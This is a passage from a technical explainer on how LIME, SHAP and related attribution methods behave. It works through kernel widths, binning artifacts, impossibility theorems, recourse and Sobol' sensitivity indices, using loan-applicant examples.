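That analysis used a modified LIME, which measured the actual distance between each copy and the original and drew every value from the same bell curve. Garreau and von Luxburg analysed the default version in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* and found that, for a linear model, the width did not affect the coefficients apart from sampling noise, so no choice of width could make a feature vanish. Their formula implies the same for any model that adds up a separate function of each feature, even one that cubes them.

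The width still matters when features interact. Garreau and von Luxburg trained a non-linear regression on chemical measurements of wines and explained one of its predictions at many widths. One feature's coefficient was negative at some widths and positive at others, which someone reading a single explanation could not have seen.

### What the bins do

For a linear model under the default settings, LIME's coefficient for income is the model's weight multiplied by a difference: the average income in the applicant's bin minus the mean of the other three bins' averages. Suppose the lender's linear model adds 0.01 for every £1,000 of income, and the bins have average incomes of £20,000, £31,000, £44,000 and £65,000. The refused applicant earns £30,000, which falls in the second bin (£25,000 to £37,000). The mean of the other three averages is £43,000, so the coefficient is 0.01 × (31 − 43) =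 −0.12.

Everyone else in that bin gets the same −0.12, whether they earn £26,000 or £36,000. A raise from £36,000 to £38,000 moves someone into the third bin, where the score is +0.05. The raise adds only 0.02 to the model's output, but in the explanation, income now counts in their favour instead of against them. Garreau and von Luxburg suggest that such jumps may account for some of the instability other researchers had observed in LIME.

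Salih and colleagues read a LIME weight as the change in the output when a feature rises by one unit and the others stay fixed. That is correct when LIME is run without bins. With the default bins, the −0.12 compares one income band with the rest and does not show the effect of another £1,000.

The surrogate also makes the same prediction for everyone who shares all the same bins, even though the black box distinguishes between them. It therefore cannot match the black box's output for all of them, and LIME, unlike SHAP, does not guarantee that the scores account for the whole prediction.

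Thinner bins would make the explanation more sensitive to the applicant's exact income, but they can also push the coefficients of features the model relies on close to zero. Garreau and von Luxburg used LIME to explain a linear model with ten features, whose training data were spread evenly between −10 and 10, at an input near the centre. With four bins per feature, LIME returned substantial coefficients. With five, all ten were close to zero. When the number of bins is odd, an input near the centre falls in the middle bin, whose average equals the mean of the other bins' averages, so the difference in the formula is zero however large the model's weights are. Garreau and von Luxburg also found artifacts in explanations of decision trees that could mislead users, which is a concern for a lender whose model is an ensemble of decision trees.

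They also proved that, with enough copies, the default version gives a score of zero to any feature that the black box never uses, a guarantee that observational SHAP scores lack. Similar work covers the versions without bins. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) derives the coefficients for text and finds them meaningful for linear models and simple decision trees. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) finds that for smooth models, the score of a patch resembles the sum of its pixels' *integrated gradients*. A pixel's integrated gradient is its change from a reference image multiplied by the average slope of the output along the way.

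### How LIME differs from KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP fits the same kind of regression as LIME but weights the perturbed copies of the input differently. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) had already described LIME's published examples as approximate Shapley values with a different weighting.

LIME gives the most weight to perturbed copies of the input with nearly all features on. KernelSHAP gives equally high weight to copies with nearly all features on and copies with nearly all features off, and it drops LIME's complexity penalty. Lundberg and Lee described LIME's choices of weighting and penalty as heuristic.

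The model that returns 10 for two yeses shows what the weights do. Its expected output is 2.5 with neither feature known, 5 with one and 10 with both. Suppose LIME's regression receives these four cases equally often, and gives a weight of 1 to the case with both features on, w to each case with one off, and w² to the case with both off. Each coefficient is then

(5 + 2.5w) / (1 + w)

A very wide kernel has w close to 1 and gives 3.75, the same as SHAP, though the two do not generally agree when there are more than two features. A very narrow kernel has w close to 0 and gives 5. The default width for two features gives 3.96. The result depends on the width because each feature adds 5 when the other is known and 2.5 when it is not, and a narrower kernel gives more weight to the cases where the other is known.

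A score of 5 is the better answer for someone who wants to know how far the expected output would fall if one feature became unknown, because that output would fall from 10 to 5. But the two scores would then add up to 10, which is more than the gap of 7.5 that SHAP divides.

### Explanations as approximations

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, treat LIME, KernelSHAP and six other methods as versions of one procedure. The analyst chooses a distribution of altered inputs, called a *neighbourhood*, and an error measure, then finds the linear model with the smallest expected error. Occlusion, for example, switches off one feature at a time. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the input many times and averages the slopes of the output.

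This view connects methods that look unrelated. The slope of z³ is 3z², and its average over normal noise with standard deviation s is 3s², which is exactly what LIME without bins returned. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (Galinkin, 2022) describes a general proof by Agarwal and others that SmoothGrad and *C-LIME*, a variant of LIME for continuous data, give the same explanation on average when both use the same normal noise.

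It also explains how methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. Here are four scores for the refused applicant's income, all from the same linear model:

| Method | What it compares £30,000 with | Score |
|---|---|---|
| C-LIME | Slightly higher and lower incomes | +0.01 per £1,000 |
| LIME with default bins | The other three income bins | −0.12 |
| KernelSHAP with all applicants as the baseline | The average income of £40,000 | −0.10 |
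| LIME or KernelSHAP with zero as "off" | No income | +0.30 |

*Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) recommends both SHAP and LIME to clinical researchers who ask why a specific patient received a prediction. In the lender's case, that question has at least four answers, two positive and two negative. A clinician would need to know the comparison as well as the score.

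Han and colleagues prefer methods that return the black box's weights whenever it is linear. On continuous features, C-LIME and SmoothGrad do this, while LIME and KernelSHAP with zero as "off" return each weight multiplied by the feature's value. Switching a feature between its value and zero can also miss how the model behaves between those two points. A model that returns sin(πx) gives 0 at both x = 1 and x = 0, so x appears to have no effect when it is switched from 1 to 0. Han and colleagues therefore recommend noise for continuous features and switching for features that are either on or off. This is sensible for recovering the weights, but calculating how much this applicant's income contributed also requires the income itself.

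They also prove what they call a *no free lunch theorem*. However accurate a linear explanation is in one neighbourhood, its largest error in some other neighbourhood is at least as big as the largest error of the best single linear model over all possible inputs. In the cube example, the line with slope 0.03 predicts 0.03 at z = 1, where the black box returns 1. The line with slope 3 predicts 0.3 at z = 0.1, where the black box returns 0.001. The theorem doesn't identify the bad neighbourhood, which could be far from any input that matters. It therefore doesn't discredit any particular explanation, but it means that asking for the best explanation is pointless until the analyst specifies a neighbourhood.

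Tests of explanations have the same problem. A method tends to do best when the test alters the inputs in the same way the method does. Han and colleagues explained 100 predictions of a neural network that estimates a country's life expectancy from 20 features. They altered the features that each method ranked as least important and checked how little the output changed. LIME and KernelSHAP were among the best methods when they set those features to zero, but SmoothGrad and plain gradients did best when they added noise instead.

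### Fit scores and proposed repairs

Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how well the surrogate matches the black box on the altered copies and showing the result to the user. A common measure is R², the share of the variation in the black box's outputs that the surrogate reproduces. A low R² means that the linear surrogate misses most of what the black box does near the original input.

A high R² is less informative, and R² cannot be relied on to choose the width. For the cube, it is

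(3s⁴)² / (s² × 15s⁶) = 0.6

whatever the value of s. The explanation with a slope of 0.03 and the one with a slope of 3 fit their neighbourhoods equally well.

If the software computes R² on the same copies it used to fit the surrogate, the score will also be too optimistic. Han and colleagues knew of no LIME implementation that sets some copies aside for testing, so the surrogate may overfit when there are few copies. Testing on fresh copies would solve this, but the score would still be an average over the neighbourhood. In *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg ran LIME 100 times on one input of their linear model and compared the surrogate's prediction with the black box's output at that input. The errors clustered around a value other than zero, so the surrogate was consistently wrong at the input it was supposed to explain.

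*Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook the uncertainty in fitting the surrogate. The obvious way to reduce variation between runs is to use more perturbed copies of the input, and Garreau and von Luxburg proved that the coefficients from LIME's default version converge as the number of copies grows.

The number of copies required can be very large when the kernel is narrow. Suppose a text has 20 distinct words, each copy keeps or deletes every word with equal probability, and the kernel is so narrow that only copies missing at most two words count. About one in 5,000 copies will qualify. *GLIME* (2023) gives a number of copies that is always enough for this kind of sampling. That number increases at least sixteenfold with each additional feature, and about 160,000-fold when the kernel width falls from 1 to 0.5. Far fewer may be enough in practice, since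 this is a worst-case guarantee. Drawing copies close to the input would also be less wasteful than drawing them everywhere and discounting most of them.

Repeating the whole procedure and reporting the spread of the scores, as Garreau and von Luxburg do in their experiments, shows users how much of a score is noise. Neither repetition nor more copies helps users choose the width. With enough copies, LIME will return 3 for the cube on every run at one width and 0.03 on every run at another.

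No one has found a generally correct width. In *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg called the search for a well-founded rule "still open". In a later paper, they recommend large widths and consider the default satisfactory, because very small widths shrink every coefficient to zero and the changes of sign seemed to occur at smaller widths. But as the width grows, all copies end up with nearly equal weight, and the score for income approaches a multiple of the amount by which the average output for copies in the applicant's income bin exceeds the average for all copies. This score is more stable, but apart from the choice of bins it has little to do with this applicant.

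In their experiments, Ribeiro and colleagues chose the width by cross-validation, trying several settings and keeping the one that performed best on held-out data. That works if the analyst has a measure of performance that reflects what the explanation is for. As the cube shows, fit alone may not distinguish between the candidates.

An analyst can at least compute the LIME scores at several widths and report any whose sign or rank changes. Choosing the range before running LIME, in units the applicant understands, is better still. It is reasonable to ask how the model's output responds when income varies by about £2,000, or by about £15,000, and for a tree ensemble the two answers may well differ.

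## What mathematical proofs show about the limits

An applicant who learns that income has a SHAP score of −0.10 will probably want to know whether a raise would help. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that nobody can reliably tell from the score alone without already knowing a good deal about the model. Other researchers have proved related limits on what attributions can reveal. The proofs assume that the method computes its scores exactly, so a faster computer or a larger sample would not remove these limits.

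### The same score for opposite behaviour

When a model has only one feature, that feature's SHAP score is the prediction minus the average output, whichever value function the analyst chooses. In a hypothetical example, three models use only income, and applicants' incomes are spread evenly from zero to £80,000. The table gives each model's output at five incomes, and the output follows a straight line between those points.

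| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output at £0 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Output at £20,000 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Output at £30,000 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Output at £40,000 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Output at £80,000 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Average output | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Score for an income of £30,000 | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 |

For someone on £30,000, a raise of £10,000 adds 0.10 to Model A's output, leaves Model B's unchanged and takes 0.10 off Model C's. All three models still give the same score because it compares the applicant's output with everyone else's, and the outputs for people on £70,000, for example, can offset any differences between the models near £30,000. Models can also behave identically near the applicant and have different scores. If Model B's output rose to 1.00 at £80,000, its average would be 0.55 and the score would be −0.15, but a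 raise of £10,000 would still leave the applicant's output unchanged.

Bilodeau and colleagues construct their counterexamples by letting the model behave in any way near the input, then choosing the slope of a straight line further out to produce whatever score they want. The argument applies to every method that is *complete* and *linear*. Completeness, also called efficiency, requires the scores to add up to the gap between the prediction and the average. Linearity concerns models without interactions. If the output is the sum of one function of income, one of debt and one of postcode, income must get the score it would get if its function were the whole model. Adding functions of debt and postcode to the three models above would therefore leave income's score at −0.10. Interventional SHAP and integrated gradients both have these two properties.

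The theorem is a limit on tests. Suppose an auditor wants to detect models whose output falls as income rises from about £30,000. The auditor's rule may use the score in any way, and may also toss coins. The rule's *sensitivity* is its chance of detecting a fall, and its *specificity* is its chance of correctly reporting a rise, each measured on the model for which the rule does worst. The theorem states that

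specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

In the counterexamples, models A and C have the same score, so a rule based on that score must report a fall with the same probability, p, for both. Its sensitivity is therefore at most p and its specificity at most 1 − p, so the two can sum to at most 1. An auditor who ignores the score and tosses a fair coin reaches this limit, with 0.5 for each.

The theorem requires two assumptions. First, the feature can vary continuously around the input, and some of the baseline data lie outside the range the auditor is asking about. Second, the auditor cannot rule out models like A and C in advance. Moderately sized neural networks can produce such functions, but linear models cannot. Bilodeau and colleagues prove the theorem for interventional SHAP, and their proof also covers the observational version when the features are independent. They expect a similar result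 for correlated features but leave it to later work.

The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues does not cover LIME, because LIME's scores need not add up to the difference between the model's prediction and its average prediction. The no free lunch theorem of Han and colleagues does cover LIME, but it does not specify where the explanation's large error occurs, whereas Bilodeau and colleagues prove a failure in the neighbourhood of inputs that the auditor is asking about.

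The value −0.10 can fairly be defended as correct for all three models. In each of them, the applicant's income accounts for a prediction 0.10 below average, which is all that Shapley's rule guarantees. But this defence is less help to people who use SHAP to predict the effects of changes. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of cancer trials in which researchers interpreted Shapley values close to zero as meaning that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the trial's hazard ratio, its measure of patient survival.

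### A feature that settles the prediction but scores zero

The theorem requires features with more than two values, so it does not cover eligibility criteria, which either apply or do not. A score of zero can also mislead with yes/no features, because positive and negative contributions can cancel.

Suppose a model predicts how many payments a borrower will miss. It has two features, whether the borrower has a guarantor and whether the borrower owns a home, and all four combinations are equally common.

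| Guarantor | Owns a home | Predicted missed payments |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Yes | No | 1 |
| No | Yes | 0 |
| No | No | 4 |

For a borrower with both a guarantor and a home, the model predicts 1, while the average prediction is 1.5. Learning about the guarantor first lowers the expected output from 1.5 to 1, and learning about it second raises the expected output from 0.5 to 1. These changes cancel, so the guarantor scores 0. Learning about the home first lowers the expected output from 1.5 to 0.5, and learning about it second changes nothing, so the home's score is the average, −0.5. But the model predicts 1 for everyone with a guarantor, whether or not they own a home. The scores therefore give all the credit to the home, which could not have changed this borrower's prediction, and none to the guarantor, which determined it.

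The features here are independent, so switching between the interventional and observational value functions would not help.

*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives several such examples. One is a small decision tree with three features. The only feature that matters to the prediction gets a score of 0, and the other two get about 0.08 and −0.5. Another example has two continuous features, and its output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in its inputs, so the problem also occurs in models whose output has no sudden jumps. At the input being explained, one feature determines the output but gets a score of 0, while the other gets 0.5.

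The standard used here for whether a feature matters comes from formal logic. An *abductive explanation* is a set of features whose current values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take. No feature can be dropped from the set without losing that guarantee. A feature is *relevant* if it belongs to at least one such set. For the borrower above, the guarantor alone guarantees a prediction of 1, so the guarantor is relevant and the home is not.

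A feature can be relevant even if changing it alone would not change the output. Suppose a lender approves anyone who has a guarantor or owns a home. If an applicant has both, losing one would not change the decision. Both features are still relevant, because each is enough for approval by itself.

Létoffé and colleagues call SHAP scores misleading whenever an irrelevant feature gets a score other than zero or a relevant one gets zero. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that for any number of yes/no features, there are functions for which the scores rank an irrelevant feature as more important than a relevant one. It leaves for future research the question of how common such functions are.

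*The Explanation Game* (2025) traces the problem to the averages in SHAP's value function. These averages include parts of the input space that have no bearing on the prediction, and a modeller can change the outputs there to produce almost any scores. For example, if the missed-payments model predicted 2 missed payments instead of 4 for borrowers with neither a guarantor nor a home, the guarantor's score would rise from 0 to 0.25 and the home's from −0.5 to −0.25, even though the predictions for borrowers with a guarantor would stay the same.

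An obvious objection is that calling the scores misleading assumes users want to know which features guarantee the prediction. SHAP instead divides up the difference between this borrower's prediction and the average. Before anyone knows about the guarantor, home ownership is informative, because homeowners miss half a payment on average and other borrowers miss 2.5. Someone who wanted to know why this borrower's prediction is lower than average could find the score of −0.5 for home ownership reasonable.

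The examples are still a good reason not to call SHAP scores "importance" without explanation, because most people would take zero importance to mean that the feature made no difference. The null player property guarantees that a feature that never changes the model's output scores zero, but a feature that scores zero may also have raised the output a great deal when added to some sets of features and lowered it as much when added to others.

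Létoffé and colleagues propose to repair SHAP by keeping Shapley's formula but changing the value function. In their version, v(S) is 1 if fixing the features in S guarantees the prediction and 0 otherwise. For the borrower with both features, the guarantor then scores 1 and the home 0. Under the lender's either/or rule, each feature scores a half. A feature scores zero exactly when it is irrelevant. The method also works for categories that have no numerical order.

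These scores have gaps too, since they don't show whether a feature pushed the output up or down. For numerical outputs, the analyst also has to decide how close two outputs must be to count as the same prediction, and the scores can depend heavily on that decision. Suppose a linear model gives nonzero weight to each of three continuous features, including income and debt. If only the exact output counts, guaranteeing it requires fixing all three features, so each scores a third. Income would score the same as debt even if its weight were 1,000 times larger.

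Checking a guarantee over all possible inputs is also impractical for complex models. The researchers' software, nuSHAP, can check a sample of inputs instead, but then a "guarantee" means only that the sample contained no exception. They compared nuSHAP's feature rankings with SHAP's on 11 datasets, using five types of model and giving both programs the same sampled inputs. They measured overlap on a scale from 0 to 1, giving most weight to the top few features. When they ranked SHAP scores by size regardless of sign, average overlap ranged from 0.84 on a small dataset of iris flowers to zero on images of handwritten digits.

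The conclusion that the two sets of rankings are essentially uncorrelated is exaggerated for the smallest datasets but fair for several of the larger ones. The comparison confirms that the choice of value function has large practical effects. It cannot establish which ranking is better, because the two programs measure different things.

Létoffé and colleagues also think researchers should reassess the most significant published conclusions that rest on SHAP. That seems right for conclusions that treat a low score as proof that a feature had no influence, but it is harder to justify for studies that used the scores only to divide the difference between a prediction and the average prediction among the features.

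### What the scores leave open

An auditor usually wants to know more than how a model treated one applicant. Günther and colleagues asked when an explanation of one prediction reveals anything about the model's behaviour on other inputs.

Günther and colleagues begin with what the auditor already knows, for example that the model is a decision tree and that it returned 0.40 for this applicant. Many trees fit that description. The explanation rules out those that would have produced a different explanation. They call the explanation *informative* if the remaining set is less complex than the original one.

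Their measure of complexity, *Rademacher complexity*, works as follows:

1. Draw some inputs at random.
2. Toss a coin for each one and label it +1 or −1.
3. Find the model in the set whose outputs match the labels best, and record how well it does.
4. Average the result over many draws and tosses.

If the models consistent with an explanation can match any labels on a group of inputs, the auditor learns nothing from the explanation about how the true model labels those inputs. An explanation can rule out some models and still be uninformative, because the remaining models might still be able to match any labels.

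A linear model's slopes and one prediction determine the whole function, so an explanation that gives the slopes is as informative as possible. An explanation that only repeated the prediction would be perfectly faithful but would add no information.

Interventional SHAP scores are uninformative if the auditor knows only that the model is a decision tree of unlimited depth. An applicant's scores depend only on the average output and on the outputs for inputs that share at least one exact feature value with the applicant. When features are continuous, randomly drawn applicants almost never share an exact value. A sufficiently deep tree can therefore give each of them any output, using a tiny leaf for each one, while its outputs elsewhere produce the required SHAP scores.

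The step about shared values assumes continuous features, so the proof does not apply directly to data with many categories. Thousands of applicants may live in Northside, for example, and the model's treatment of them does affect the Northside applicant's scores.

Faithful scores can be uninformative too. In a *generalised additive model*, the output is a sum of separate functions of each feature, and each SHAP score is exactly the value of that feature's function minus its average. This case is very favourable to SHAP, but Günther and colleagues prove that the scores are still uninformative if the separate functions can be trees of unlimited depth. For example, the score for an income of £30,000 is exactly right, but the function could have a very different value at £30,001.

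For trees of limited depth, SHAP scores are informative as long as the complexity measure uses enough random inputs. The scores add up to the prediction minus the model's average output, a property called efficiency, so anyone who knows the prediction and all the scores can calculate that average. A shallow tree has few leaves, and if it needs all of them to match the random labels, it has none left to produce the right average.

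An explanation consisting only of the model's average output would count as informative for the same reason, and any reduction in complexity, however small, meets the definition. Being informative in this sense is therefore a minimum requirement and doesn't show that an explanation is useful. One result covers a single shallow tree and the other covers trees of unlimited depth, so neither settles how much SHAP reveals about a typical ensemble, with 1,000 trees of depth ten.

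Another of their examples concerns inputs that cannot occur. Suppose two features are always equal in the data, and the auditor already knows the model's average output. Interventional SHAP runs the model on cases where the features differ, and a modeller can freely choose the outputs for those cases. The same scores are then compatible with every pattern of behaviour on the real cases. Kumar and colleagues had illustrated the same weakness with the product of two features, but here the auditor learns nothing about the real cases from the scores.

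Explanations based on slopes have different requirements. If the model could be any differentiable function, its slope at one input is uninformative, because a tiny wiggle can produce any slope there without affecting the output anywhere else. The wiggle can be too small to notice in practice. Even if the auditor knows that the outputs are very close to some linear function, the slope at one point may come entirely from the wiggle.

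To solve this, Günther and colleagues have to limit how fast the slope can change as well as how steep the function can be. With both limits, the slope at the applicant's income constrains the output at nearby incomes, which makes the explanation informative.

They treat LIME as an approximation to the slope and expect many of these results to carry over to methods that average slopes over small neighbourhoods. They do not prove this for LIME, and it is most plausible for versions that alter continuous inputs slightly. LIME's default settings for tables compare whole income bands, so a wiggle near £30,000 would have little effect on those comparisons.

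One remedy is to attach a guarantee to the explanation. For example, the lender could report the slope for income and certify that the slope changes only slowly within £5,000 of the applicant's income. Günther and colleagues prove that slopes with such a certificate are informative for every differentiable function with a limit on its steepness, whereas slopes alone are not. The certificate has to come from someone with enough access to the model to verify it, so it would not help an outsider who must take the lender's word.

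They find it hard to imagine that uncertified explanations could satisfy the EU's AI Act, which gives people affected by certain automated decisions a right to an explanation. That depends on what the explanation is for. If applicants only want to know how their own prediction compares with the average, SHAP can show this without revealing how the lender treats anyone else. But an applicant who suspects unequal treatment needs to know how the lender treats others, and the proofs show that this information is missing.

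### Advice that has to jump

Applicants may care less about understanding the model than about getting a different decision. Researchers call the changes that would achieve this *recourse*. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) proves that for some models, no attribution method can always point towards recourse and also give similar people similar explanations.

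The proof treats the scores as directions, so a positive score is advice to increase the feature and a negative score is advice to reduce it. A method is *recourse sensitive* if following its advice can always lead to a sufficient improvement for anyone who has one within reach. It is *robust* if its explanation changes continuously with the input, without sudden jumps.

A simple example is a model that returns x². Suppose someone wants to raise the output by at least 1 and can change x by at most 2. A person at x = −1 has to move left, and a person at x = 1 has to move right. Anyone between −0.75 and 0.75 can succeed by going either way. A recourse-sensitive score, whose sign shows a direction that works, must be negative at −1 and positive at 1. If the score changes continuously, it must be zero somewhere in between. At that point it shows no direction, even though both would work.

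The theorem extends this to any measure of improvement that depends only on the outputs before and after the change, apart from trivial cases in which everyone or no one can succeed. For each such measure, there is a continuous model on which every attribution method fails one of the two requirements. The problem also affects counterfactual explanations. If a model rejects everyone inside a circle and accepts everyone outside, the smallest change that gets a person near the centre accepted is toward the nearest edge, but a tiny step across the centre moves the nearest edge to the opposite side.

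A more familiar case comes from van Erven's attempts to get a transport card for the Dutch railways. The website kept rejecting his photograph, and he could not work out why. Fokkema and colleagues imagined a system that rejects pictures with too little contrast between the person and the background. A user can fix a rejected picture by making the background either darker or lighter.

LIME, SHAP and several gradient-based methods were tested on two rejected pictures. On one, the gradient-based methods and one of two versions of LIME pointed towards a change that would increase the contrast. On the other, none of the methods did. Most gave every pixel a score of zero, one version of LIME gave all pixels the same large positive score, and SHAP gave them tiny negative scores. Making the whole picture lighter or darker would not have increased the contrast. Two pictures are too few to show how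 often the methods fail this way, but they show that a very ordinary rule can cause the failure.

Fokkema and colleagues expect the conflict to arise in most models more complicated than a linear one. They would give up continuity before recourse, since advice that changes suddenly is better than advice that doesn't work. Another option is to report every direction that works, so that the person near x = 0 learns about both directions. If the set of acceptable inputs is convex, meaning it has no dents or holes, the direction to the nearest acceptable input provides recourse and changes continuously.

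Unstable explanations are therefore not always wrong, but the theorem does not make every jump unavoidable. LIME's scores jump at the edges of its bins even for the lender's linear model, whose weights would give advice that is both continuous and useful. SHAP has a different problem with the same model. It gives a below-average income a negative score, and someone who treated that score as advice would try to earn less.

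### How often trained models behave like this

A proof that a method fails on some model does not show that it fails on the models lenders use. Training favours functions that fit the data, and these may be smoother and simpler than the functions in the proofs. However, the counterexamples are fairly ordinary, and include x², a table with four rows and functions made of a few straight lines.

Bilodeau and colleagues calculated how often the sign of a score is wrong in a simple family of models, in which the output is axⁿ − x and a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. In the quadratic case, suppose the baseline data have a mean of 0 and a mean square of 0.5. At x = 1, the slope is 2a − 1 and the score for any complete method is 0.5a − 1. The signs differ whenever a is between 0.5 and 2, which happens 29% of the time. When a is 1, for instance, the output is rising but the score is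 −0.5. The result shows that errors need not be rare even among very simple models, although the family is artificial and the 29% is not an estimate for real ones.

They also tested trained networks, using five tables of data (wines, credit applications, chess positions, proteins and abalone) and three collections of small images. For each dataset, they trained ten networks that differed only in their random starting points and explained each network's predictions for 20 test examples. To find the right answers, they varied one feature at a time, usually by up to 10% of its range in either direction, and ran the network on 20 altered copies of the example.

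Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether attribution methods could show if increasing a feature would raise the output more than decreasing it, and whether they could identify the features to which the output was unusually sensitive. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some tabular datasets but failed on others. On images, every method was close to chance. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that the networks trained on tabular data were simple enough for gradients to describe them well.

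The first task put SHAP at an unnecessary disadvantage. It used the rule that increasing a feature would help if the feature's score was above some threshold. For a linear model, a feature's SHAP score is its weight multiplied by the person's value minus the average. If people are as likely to be above the average as below it by any given amount, the rule performs no better than chance, even for a model this simple. A careful user could correct for this by checking which side of the average the person is on. LIME needed no such correction because the researchers ran it without bins on slightly altered inputs, which made its scores close to slopes.

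This objection does not apply to the second task, which used only the size of the scores. SHAP's poor results there are therefore better evidence against using the scores to find the features a network is sensitive to. The image results are weaker evidence, because the SHAP software covered up groups of pixels, whereas the correct answers concerned changes to single pixels. The experiments make it hard to dismiss the theorem as a result about contrived functions, but they cover only two tasks and small networks, and they don't include tree ensembles.

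Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what question needs an answer and then running the model on inputs that answer it. They give a guarantee for detecting whether a feature affects the output at all within some range. If the output can change by at most L for each unit of change in the feature, the range has length δ and the smallest effect worth detecting is ε, then n random trials detect an effect with probability of at least

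1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

and never report one that does not exist. With L = 1, a range of 0.05 and a smallest effect of 0.01, five trials give a probability of 92%. Varying ten features together takes roughly 20,000 trials for a probability above 90%, and the number grows exponentially with the number of features. That makes the method impractical for searching all the pixels of an image at once. For ten features, it takes a tenth as many runs as a KernelSHAP explanation with 2,000 sets and 100 background rows.

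The guarantee depends on a limit L on how fast the model's output can change. Tree ensembles have no such limit because their outputs jump, and random trials could miss a jump that affects only a narrow range of inputs. But an applicant who has a specific change in mind does not need the limit, because running the model once with that change shows the result.

Knowing more about the model can rule out some of the counterexamples without making the score sufficient. Suppose the three lenders had trained their models so that a higher income could never lower the output. That would rule out Model C but not A or B, so an applicant on £30,000 with a score of −0.10 still could not tell whether a £10,000 raise would help. Running the model again with an income of £40,000 would show the effect of the raise. Model A returns 0.50, which is enough for approval, and Model B still returns 0.40.

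## Whether sensitivity to inputs reveals robustness or reasoning

Engineers used *sensitivity analysis*, which means changing a model's inputs and watching its outputs, long before SHAP and LIME existed. SHAP is mathematically related to some of the standard measures of sensitivity. This connection suggests the objection that SHAP and LIME scores show how robust a model's output is but nothing about how the model reasons.

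### How engineers measure sensitivity

*Sobol’ Indices* (Owen, 2016) gives examples of what engineers study this way, including the lift and drag of an aircraft wing, climate projections and the predicted effects of a malaria eradication strategy. Engineers usually have only code, not a formula, and the code is often slow. They want to know which inputs matter so they can concentrate on those and hold the rest fixed. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (Palar, Saves and colleagues, 2026) describes engineers who first analyse the whole range of inputs to find the dominant variables, then use local scores to examine particular cases such as a critical failure.

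The simplest measure is the derivative, the slope of the output with respect to one input. A slope describes a single point, so engineers may average its square over the whole range of inputs. Duan and Ökten (2023), in *Derivative-Based Shapley Value for Global Sensitivity Analysis and Machine Learning Explainability*, cite a proof that an input with a small enough average cannot account for much of the variation in the output. A large average proves much less. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are each spread evenly between 0 and 1, and

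f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 0.01 sin(200πx₂)

The average squared slope is 1 for x₁ and about 20 for x₂, because the sine wave is steep even though it is tiny. But x₁ accounts for 99.9% of the variance.

Engineers can also make larger changes to one input at a time. The results are easy to interpret, but this method can miss inputs that work together. For example, the model that returns 10 for two yeses and 0 otherwise returns 0 for someone with two noes. Changing either answer alone does nothing, but changing both raises the output to 10. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (Fel, Cadène and colleagues, 2021) makes the same point about photographs of faces, where covering only an eye or only the mouth might barely affect a network's output, but covering both might affect it a lot.

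### Dividing up the variance

The mathematician Ilya Sobol' proposed measures that take such combinations into account. They treat the inputs as random and independent, and divide the variance of the output among them. Each input has a *first-order* index, S, and a *total* index, T:

Sᵢ = Var( E[f | xᵢ] ) / Var(f)

Tᵢ = E[ Var(f | all inputs except xᵢ) ] / Var(f)

The first-order index is the share of the output variance that would disappear, on average, after learning the value of xᵢ. The total index is the share that would remain, on average, after learning every input except xᵢ.

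In the two-yes model, a quarter of people get 10 and the rest get 0, so the output's variance is 18.75. The expected output is 5 when the first feature is yes and 0 when it is no, and those two values have a variance of 6.25. The first feature's first-order index is therefore 6.25 / 18.75, or one third. Once the second feature is known, the remaining variance is 25 if it is yes and 0 if it is no, which averages 12.5. The first feature's total index is therefore 12.5 / 18.75, or two thirds.

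*Functional ANOVA* (short for analysis of variance) shows where the difference comes from. It splits the output into an average, a part for each input alone and a part for each combination of inputs:

| Features 1 and 2 | Average | Feature 1 alone | Feature 2 alone | Interaction | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes | 2.5 | +2.5 | +2.5 | +2.5 | 10 |
| Yes, no | 2.5 | +2.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 | 0 |
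| No, yes | 2.5 | −2.5 | +2.5 | −2.5 | 0 |
| No, no | 2.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 | +2.5 | 0 |

Each of the three columns after the average has a variance of 6.25. A feature's first-order index includes only the variance from its own column, and its total index also includes the variance from the interaction.

Owen's slides include a model of a river overflowing a dyke. After 100,000 runs, the total indices for the height of the overflow were 0.35 for the river's maximum annual flow, 0.28 for the height of the dyke and 0.19 for the river level downstream. The length of the stretch of river had an index of less than one millionth, so a modeller could fix it at any plausible value. The total indices for flooding and maintenance costs add up to about 1.18, which is above 1 because the inputs interact and the total indices count each interaction more than once.

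The flood model is a formula short enough to fit on one slide, which is unusual for this kind of work, so anyone could read how it calculates the overflow. The indices instead measured how much of the uncertainty about the overflow comes from each input.

### From Sobol' indices to SHAP

In 2014 Owen applied Shapley's rule to the same problem. His value function is the variance that a set of inputs explains, Var(E[f | x_S]), and the resulting scores are called *Shapley effects*. *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* (Owen and Prieur, 2016) restates his result that when inputs are independent, the rule splits the variance of each interaction equally among the inputs involved. In the two-yes model, each feature gets its own 6.25 plus half of the interaction's 6.25, for a total of 9.375, half of the model's variance.

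| Measure | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order index | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Shapley effect | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
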